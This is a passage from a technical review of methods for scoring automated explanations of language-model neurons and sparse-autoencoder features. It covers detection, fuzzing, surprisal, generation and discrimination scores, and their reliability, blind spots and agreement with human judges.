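Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" would score well on fuzzing, because the correct marks are always on "stop" and the incorrect ones are usually on some other word. Detection could expose the error if the test includes passages where "stop" appears in other contexts. An explanation such as "encouragement to keep going" might score well on detection without identifying the active word, which fuzzing would reveal. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

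**Surprisal** scoring does not ask the scorer a question. It measures how much more probable a passage *x* becomes when the explanation *z* comes before it, compared with a fixed placeholder explanation $z_0$:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

The explanation "words for calling off something planned" should make a passage about a cancelled wedding more probable, but have little effect on one about cheese. The final score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

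**Embedding** scoring treats the explanation as a search query. The score is the AUC of the similarity between the explanation's embedding and those of the passages. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and a model with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

All four methods are cheaper than simulation. With 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the scorer predicts all the tokens at once, which requires access to its output probabilities, or $18,700 if it predicts them one by one. Embedding would cost about $50.

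Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement by asking people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Detection and fuzzing also depended less on which model did the scoring. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of scores on both, but Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama. These results make a good case for replacing simulation with detection and fuzzing. But the top rating was for an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", so the ratings are probably weak evidence of whether an explanation also fits text on which the feature does not activate.

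### Precision, recall and rare features

Researchers often summarize yes-or-no answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating passages with a yes} + \text{share of other passages with a no})$$

Suppose the scorer says yes to 8 of 10 activating passages and to 3 of 10 others. Balanced accuracy is then (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which is about the median that Paulo and colleagues found for good explainers. It looks like a useful explanation. But now suppose that the feature fires on one passage in 1,000, and apply the same rates to a million passages:

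| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer says yes | 800 | 299,700 | 300,500 |
| Scorer says no | 200 | 699,300 | 699,500 |

Someone who used the explanation to search this text would find 300,500 passages, of which only 800 would activate the feature. Recall, the share of activating passages that fit the explanation, is still 80%. But precision, the share of fitting passages that activate the feature, falls from 73% (8 out of 11) in the balanced test to about 0.3% when the feature is as rare as it would be in practice.

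Plain accuracy would be even more misleading, since a scorer that always predicted no activation would be right 99.9% of the time. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) therefore reports the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. In the example, it is 0.76 on the 20 test passages and 0.005 on the million. F1 doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it also depends on how common activating passages are in the test.

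*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why a test needs both precision and recall. A neuron that fires on pets is tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column is intersection over union (IoU), the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

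| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that fires on pets, recall can't distinguish the description "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog" or "cat". Many evaluations have nevertheless measured only recall. As *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also points out, showing people a neuron's top-activating examples and asking whether the description fits measures only recall.

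Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two checks. They took the correct concept for a unit and made it too narrow, by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad, by adding labels. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 measures they tried, five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. AUC failed, and so did correlation when they computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues had.

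AUC can be high even when the explanation of a rare feature is far too broad. Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 passages in a million, and its explanation fits all of them plus 1,000 others. The explanation is twice as broad as it should be, and its precision is 0.5. Yet the scorer correctly rejects 998,000 of the 999,000 silent passages, so balanced accuracy, which equals AUC for yes-or-no predictions, is 0.9995. This problem affects surprisal and embedding scores, as well as the versions of detection and fuzzing in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which report AUC.

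A larger test may still fail to detect low precision. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. Even if a scorer correctly rejected all 100 non-activating passages, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. For a feature that fires on one passage in 1,000, precision could then be about 3%. A random sample would need thousands of non-activating passages to rule out precision that low.

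The practical alternative is to use hard negatives, which are silent passages that closely resemble activating ones. For the "don't stop" feature, these would be passages with "stop" in other contexts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares random negatives with hard ones taken from text that activates a similar feature. For randomly chosen features in Gemma 2 2B, the detection AUC was 0.83 with random negatives and 0.71 with hard ones. Scores fell in all eight models studied, from a range of 0.72–0.83 to a range of 0.64–0.71. Some of the success with random negatives therefore came from how easy they were to rule out. Hard negatives better test whether an explanation's wording is exact, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often the explanation would be right on ordinary text, where close calls are less common.

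McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, asks whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from other features. Of 722 features that people had described by hand, 82% shared their description with at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. All 101 can get high detection scores because detection scoring doesn't compare features with each other.

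McCann proposes a discrimination score to fix this. Each feature is first matched with its closest neighbours, the features that tend to fire on the same text. The scorer then sees one passage that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the one that better fits the explanation. An explanation that fits both equally would score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, McCann estimates that the method takes roughly 32 times as much computation as detection.

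The figure of 101 features somewhat overstates the problem. These features come from 18 places across two models, and two layers may well each have a feature for plural nouns, in which case the shared description is correct. Shared descriptions are more worrying when the features are at the same place in the same model, as with nine features that people had labelled "promotes plural verb forms". That label doesn't help distinguish the nine from one another.

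### Writing new text that fits the explanation

Generation-based scoring creates hard cases instead of searching a corpus for them. It measures whether new text written to fit an explanation activates the unit, the kind of test used earlier for PRISM's descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht explain that an early version, SASC (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), took the average activation on the new text and subtracted the average on unrelated text. SASC expressed this difference in standard deviations of the unit's activation.

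*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to vision. An image generator produces pictures from the explanation, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is again the AUC. For example, if the control activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the generated ones are 1.5 and 4, the generated image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83. The other score measures how much more strongly the unit responds to the generated images, calculated as the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

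To check the method, Kopf and colleagues applied it to the output neurons of image classifiers, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one class. In the network ResNet18, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for a random class name. The test therefore distinguishes correct explanations from unrelated ones, but distinguishing them from nearly correct ones is much harder.

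Generating passages from an explanation mainly tests its precision. If the explanation is "cancelled flights", every generated passage will mention a cancelled flight and activate the calling-off feature, so the explanation will get a perfect score even though it leaves out matches, weddings and tram plans. Tests on top-activating examples have the opposite weakness, since they favour explanations that are too broad, so the two kinds of test work best together.

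When generated text fails to activate an SAE feature, the explanation may be wrong, or the feature may be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these cases by testing the feature without an explanation. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

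Tian and colleagues tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of their explanations, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check whether the generated passages were suitable, people compared new passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the new ones came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it, so the failures were usually due to the feature rather than to unsuitable passages.

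The problem affects only about 6% of well-explained features, but it could have serious consequences. If a feature's examples are all harmful requests, an auditor might rely on it to detect such requests, even if it misses half of them. Sensitivity also falls as the dictionary grows. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. These averages may be too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

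They also found that the new passages were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt included an automated explanation with the examples than when it included the examples alone. Based on the samples they read, they attributed this to explanations that were too general.

### Errors in the highest-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested whether a high simulation score guarantees an accurate explanation. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the explanation. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

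Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. On average, a neuron did not activate on about a third of the words that should have activated it, and half of what did activate it did not fit the explanation. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The one for "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

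Huang and colleagues explain how an explanation with such errors can still score highly. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the explanation is wrong. The simulation test would reveal this only if "2001" appeared in one of the ten excerpts. The five top excerpts would all contain "2000". If 1% of excerpts in the corpus mention 2001, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does, so the explanation would usually get a perfect score. A test that deliberately includes both years would reveal the error.

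There are two reasons not to judge the explanations too harshly on these results. First, Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 meant that the explanation covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the missing recall must therefore come from weak activations that the explanations were not meant to cover. Second, they found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, but only among explanations that had scored between 0.8 and 1. A correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, so the result doesn't show that an explanation with a score of 0.9 is no better than one with 0.2. The precision result is harder to discount, because counting weak activations as firing makes that test easier to pass.

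A group of neurons with similar explanations might together represent a concept better than any one of them. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the combined activations of such a group, and the F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations added little.

### The scores compared

The dollar figures below are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for 100,000 features, with 100 passages each and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for methods that need one. All the scores depend on how researchers assemble the test passages. If the active token is always in the middle, for example, a scorer can identify it by its position. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines this problem.

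| Score | What it tests | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly each token activates the unit | $3,600 to $18,700 | Explanations that are too broad, if the test uses only top-activating and random passages |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the unit | $588 | Which token is responsible; near misses, if the other passages are random |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | The context that a token needs in order to activate the unit |
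| Surprisal | Whether the explanation makes activating passages more probable | Less than simulation | Explanations that are slightly too broad for a rare feature; weak agreement with human ratings |
| Embedding | Whether the explanation is close in meaning to activating passages | About $50 | Which token is responsible; weak agreement with human ratings |
| Discrimination | Whether the explanation separates a feature from its closest neighbours | About 32 times detection | Errors on text that activates neither the feature nor its neighbours |
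| Generation | Whether new text that fits the explanation activates the unit | Writing the new text and running it through the network | Activating text that the explanation leaves out |

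## Tests of whether the scores can be trusted

A score should fall when the explanation gets worse and stay about the same when someone repeats the measurement. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores fall by making correct explanations too narrow or too broad. One measure that failed compares a unit's average activation on texts that fit the explanation with its average on texts that don't, much as SASC and CoSy do. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 1,000 passages in a million and 0 on the rest. The correct explanation scores 1 − 0 = 1. If an explanation misses half of the activating passages, the average on the texts that fit it is still 1, and the average on the others rises only to 0.0005, so the score barely falls, to 0.9995.

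Later studies have tested the scores by changing the network, the sample of text, the layout of the test or the people who judge the result.

### Features of untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether scores fall when a network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of versions of them with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave the trained model new random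 noise in place of an embedding each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent input.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, and a 2023 Anthropic study found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model, so the overlap may be worse in larger models.

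The result makes sense because a random network still gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the word "cancelled" leaves a recognizable trace in its activations. An SAE can learn a feature that fires on that trace, an explainer can describe it as "the word 'cancelled'", and a scorer can confirm the description. Fuzzing suits single-word features particularly well because incorrect marks nearly always fall on a different word.

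Heap and colleagues used simplified models to study why an SAE finds sparse features in such a network at all. Suppose the input is **x** = D**z**, where **z** has only a few nonzero entries and each column of D is a direction. A random layer that multiplies the input by a matrix W produces

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The same few entries are active as before and only the directions have changed, so an SAE can search for the new directions. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in the simplified models these did not destroy the sparse structure and may have strengthened it. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much of the effect comes from the input and how much from the random network.

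The features of trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores missed. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top-activating examples. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activations across tokens is 0 if the feature fires on a single token and 2 bits if it fires equally on four. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. But entropy can't replace the scores, because it was also high in the noise control, where the features meant nothing.

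A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The explanations can still be correct, since "the word 'cancelled'" may be exactly right for a feature of a random network. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more in trained models than in random ones. Their result concerns averages over 100 features, and some individual features detect more than a single word. The feature for errors in code, for example, fired on both a misspelt variable and a division by zero. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same pipeline on a randomized copy of the model as a routine baseline.

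### Repeating the evaluation

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when researchers make different but equally reasonable choices. They varied the corpus (four options), the ten passages drawn at random from a feature's 100 most activating passages (five draws), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the explanation (three paraphrases). They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they measured purity, which is high when a feature's strongest activations all fall on passages that fit the explanation.

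Their main statistic was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 both between features and between repeated scores for the same feature, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call reliability poor below 0.5 and good at 0.75 or above. Each cell in the table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

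| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A slightly negative estimate is effectively zero, meaning that a feature's score on one draw of examples does not predict its score on the next. Simulation and detection scores change little when only the wording of an explanation changes, which suggests that they depend on the explanation's meaning. Fuzzing scores changed even when a paraphrase kept the meaning.

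The unreliability matters most to researchers who use scores to pick out features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. Two random lists of ten from 250 features would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the top-ten lists overlapped about as little as random lists, or less. A researcher who chose the ten best-explained features for closer study would therefore have chosen almost entirely different ones with another draw. This instability doesn't show in average scores; mean detection on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora.

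The sampling of examples also affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, it accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the choice among three SAE designs accounted for less than 7%. If two papers use different samples, a difference between their scores is weak evidence that one design is better.

Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature can respond to different things in different kinds of text, as the neurons in BERT did. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections of web text, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than random lists would.

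The small size of the test probably explains part of the problem. Detection used 10 activating and 10 silent passages per feature. If a scorer is right about 75% of passages, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 0.1. If the features' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1, this sampling error alone would lower the ICC to about 0.5. With 100 passages of each kind, as in the tests by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, the standard error would be about 0.03 and the ICC could reach 0.9. The measured values for detection are well below 0.5, so either the features differ by less than this assumed amount or something else is adding noise. Larger tests would still help, and detection takes little enough compute to make them practical.

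Van der Ben and colleagues define the simulation score as a correlation over tokens, but the prompt in their appendix requires one rating per text. Their simulation results may not apply to the usual method, in which the scorer makes a prediction for every token.

They recommend that researchers repeat an evaluation over several random draws and report the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked features. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap less than twice that expected by chance, as a warning. Explanations from different runs remained similar in meaning even when their scores differed widely, so comparing explanations can't replace these checks.

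### Answers in the layout of the test

A score could be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen looked for ways to answer the test questions without using the explanation. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model was the scorer and most of the passages activated the feature.

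Here are two simplified items for the invented feature that fires on words for calling off a plan:

```
Today our flight was <<cancelled>> because of heavy snow
The <<council>> met on Tuesday <<to>> discuss <<its>> <<budget>>
```

The marks alone are enough to distinguish most activating passages from silent ones, without the explanation. Neuronpedia had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was exactly in the middle in 91.3% of them. The silent passages had marks at other positions, and had more marks on average (3.6 against 1.9). A rule that classifies a passage as activating whenever its middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969. The language models, which read the explanations, reached 0.838.

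The figure of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction that may be wrong. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If Chen inferred the wrong version, the marks in the silent passages would be in different positions. If those positions were actually random, the middle-token rule would be expected to score 0.880 and to beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the positions.

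Other pipelines have similar cues. In Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma features, the peak can be anywhere in a longer passage, and the middle-token rule falls to 0.552. Counting marks still reached 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though on only 27 runs. Delphi, EleutherAI's current software for these tests, always marks the same position in silent passages, and a rule that checks this position reached 0.978 on items Chen built with delphi. Chen also found that the explainer had already seen 10 of delphi's 50 test passages for each feature, which makes the test easier for a different reason.

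OpenAI's simulation test for GPT-2 neurons mixed top-activating excerpts with random ones, so a prediction can score well just by telling the two apart. For example, if one excerpt has activations 0, 8, 0 and another has 0, 0, 0, predicting 1 for every token in the first and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.45, even though the prediction doesn't identify which token matters. OpenAI's files list the five top-activating excerpts first. On 400 neurons, Chen found that predicting activity on every token in those five excerpts and nowhere else scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have followed this rule, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 is weak evidence of accurate predictions for individual tokens.

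A cue does harm only if scorers use it or if it changes the conclusions. The language models did much worse than the simple rules, so they can't have been following those rules closely. In a few items, the middle-token cue pointed to the wrong answer. Each of three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages with no mark in the middle, and rejected all 5 non-activating passages that had one. The evidence on counting is less reassuring, because the scorers tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better.

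Chen then tested whether the cues change the ranking of features, using criteria fixed in advance. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a given set of answers. Jev simulated 49 features on the stored passages and on 64-token windows of natural text, where the peak could fall anywhere. The average score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on the natural windows, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. The stored-passage scores had a lower correlation, 0.51, with the scores of a rule that predicts activity only on the middle token. The test therefore did not show that the cue reorders features, but it used only one scorer and one SAE, and it might have missed a partial reordering. The stored passages and natural windows also differed in length and composition, so the cue may not account for the whole drop in the average.

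The danger is greater for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict activations from explanations, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much, so it could get most of the score from the passages alone. On natural windows, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193. Choi, Huang and colleagues also trained their scorer on true activations. They used different data, so Chen's result doesn't show that their scores are inflated, but the same check would be worthwhile.

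The simplest control is to shuffle the explanations, so that each feature gets one written for another. A scorer that uses the explanations should then do no better than chance. On the natural windows, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Cutting the windows at random offsets also removed the position cue. The best rule based on a single position then scored only 0.015.

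For fuzzing, Chen proposes drawing the marks in silent passages from the same distribution as those in activating passages. Let TV be the largest difference between the two kinds of passage in the probability of any set of mark patterns. A rule that sees only the marks can then have a balanced accuracy of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

For example, if the middle token is marked in 97% of activating passages and 1% of silent ones, the difference is 0.96, and a rule that ignores the explanation can score 0.98. If activating and silent passages have identical distributions, such a rule can score only 0.5. Chen derived this correction but did not build a test with it. Until there is one, Chen recommends publishing each score beside the score of the best such rule.

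### One description for many features

A shuffled explanation usually belongs to an unrelated feature, so even a vague explanation can score higher. McCann's study of shared descriptions sets a harder standard, with only 235 different descriptions for its 722 features.

McCann measured the loss of information in bits. It takes log₂ *N* bits to identify one of *N* equally likely features. If $n_a$ features share the description *a*, the uncertainty that remains after reading a description is, on average,

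$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one of four features takes 2 bits of information. If two of them are described as "plural nouns" and the other two each have a unique description, the description leaves two candidates half of the time. Choosing between two candidates takes 1 bit, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits and the descriptions supply the other 1.5. Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.5 bits, of which the descriptions supply 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

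The problem probably looks worse in this collection than it would in a random sample of features, because these features come from a study of circuits and the 15 most common descriptions all concern grammatical number or gender. But 722 features are a tiny fraction of a full modern dictionary, where each feature has many more neighbours. McCann expects automated explanations to overlap at least as much as human ones but did not test any.

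The annotators often knew more than they put in their short descriptions. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes qualified the description with words such as "mainly" or "except". For some of the "plural nouns" features, they noted that the feature fired in algebra or in scientific writing. Longer explanations could therefore reduce the overlap without changing the features.

One of McCann's corrections divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation, which requires no new model calls. For "plural nouns", which 101 features share, a detection score of 0.9 would fall to 0.9/101, or about 0.009. This correction is too crude to be useful. An explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural", and the penalty also applies to features in different layers that the same description fits correctly. The discrimination score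 avoids the wording problem because it compares passages. McCann has not run either correction with a language model, so it is unknown how much the scores of automated explanations would fall.

### Bad explanations and bad features

Every score discussed so far depends on both the quality of the explanation and the quality of the feature. If a feature fires on unrelated things, even a perfect explainer can't find a short description that scores well. A researcher who sees a low score needs to know whether to write a new explanation or train a new SAE.

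*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to separate these cases. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the explanation activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether existing text that expresses the concept activates it. Purity measures whether the strongest activations occur only on such text. Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on the model's output. In the paper's experiments, relying on simulation or any other single measure often gave an incomplete or misleading assessment. Larger explainers and prompts with more examples produced better descriptions.

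The combination of scores narrows down the cause but does not always settle it. Suppose a feature fires on any event being called off, but its explanation is "cancelled flights". Clarity and responsiveness will be high, but purity will be low because the feature also fires on cancelled matches and weddings. A feature that fires on cancelled flights and on cheese would give the same results. A broader explanation would raise purity for the first feature but not the second, because no single theme connects flights with cheese. To tell the two cases apart, someone still has to look at the examples or try another explanation.

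Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people do this. Three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours using it on the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature they inspected, they could see activating passages, explanations from three language models, and detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. Each researcher assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand, and a classifier extended these judgments to the remaining features.

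In all three results, 45% to 51% of the features had good explanations, 43% to 46% fired on examples with no coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the explainers had missed. This would mean that most low scores are due to the SAE and that better prompts would not help much.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the classifier, which did poorly. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The researchers' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The labels assigned by hand still give the general conclusion some support. Of these, 61 attributed the problem to an incoherent feature and 20 to the explainers. However, DECODE had selected many of these features for being hard to classify, so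 they are not a random sample.

The reference set is also not an independent standard, because one author made the final decisions after reading labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8. "No coherent pattern" refers only to the texts that activate a feature. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best described by their effect on the output, may need a category of their own.

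When Kim and colleagues used fixed score thresholds without human review, they identified only 10% of the incoherent features and classified 58% of them as well explained. Human researchers identified between 67% and 87%. They also found faults that no score for a single feature could reveal. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation looked accurate, and only a comparison of the two features showed that the SAE had divided the words arbitrarily.

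Researchers can also judge a feature without using an explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) asked people and language models to find the intruder among five passages. Four of the passages activated a feature, while the intruder activated other features but not that one. Someone who can reliably find the intruder has understood the feature, even if they can't put it into words. If people find the intruder easily but the feature's explanation scores poorly, the problem is probably with the explanation.

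People found the intruder 65% of the time on 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the four passages came from the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. These results are more encouraging than DECODE's, but the two studies used different models, SAEs and standards.

The accuracy may be somewhat too high. Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the test themselves and saw the same features repeatedly, so they could learn from earlier rounds. The activating passages had marks on the tokens that activated the feature, while the intruder had marks on random tokens. A person could sometimes have noticed the odd marks without understanding the feature, much as Chen's rules rely on the layout of a fuzzing test. The task also doesn't solve the problem of random networks, because the intruder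 would be easy to find if a feature fires on a single word.

Paulo and Belrose also used the method to test whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages activated the feature, but the intruder activated it at a different strength from the others. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest passages 51% of the time. If each feature had a single meaning and were either on or off, accuracy would have been close to 20%. This supports the earlier advice to show explainers examples from the whole range of activations.

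### Agreement with human judges

Most units have no known correct description, so people's judgments are the usual standard for checking automated scores, though they are not used very often. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, lists ten studies that scored descriptions by simulation and seven that included some form of human evaluation. The human evaluations measured different things, including correctness, readability and whether a unit had one meaning or several. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high simulation score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description.

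People and models agree most when they do the same task. For intruder detection, the rank correlation between human accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.85 across the 56 features. People usually did better than the model, which suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too obscure for them to see. Smaller models were less suitable. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its results correlated less with human ones. A method that takes much less compute, measuring whether a feature's activating passages have similar embeddings, had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy.

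For vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* finds that standard measures of how interpretable an SAE is do not correlate with one another. They also do not correlate with a score based on how well explanations predict activations from image captions. That score matched people's judgments in a user study. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about the same SAE depending on the measure.

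People also disagree with each other. In the DECODE study, researchers labelled the same features with only moderate to substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained. We can't expect an automated score to match human judgment more closely than people match one another.

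The choice of test passages matters as much when people take the test as when models do. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read an explanation and chose which of two passages activated the feature. The other passage was similar in meaning, so a vague explanation gave little help. This is a more demanding test than asking people whether an explanation seems to fit. The annotators did not know which method had produced each explanation, and they chose more accurately with those from the paper's trained explainer.

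Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, obtained one of the best results with human judges. They trained an SAE on embeddings of medical questions and passages, and a language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with one passage, and rated how likely the feature was to fire on that passage. Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the feature fired, and were right for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three errors, the feature fired on a passage where the experts had rated this unlikely.

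This result comes only from features whose descriptions had already worked well for a language model. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, in an SAE with 3,072 features. Across a much broader set of features, the language model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the truth on the medical texts used for training, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections. The experts judged easier features and their ratings were averaged, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.81 does not show that they are better at the task.

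The test provides some evidence that high automated scores identify descriptions that doctors can use. But with only 30 passages, an accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. The test also included no low-scoring features, so it can't show whether the experts would also have found their descriptions worse.

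## Explaining and testing what a feature does to the output

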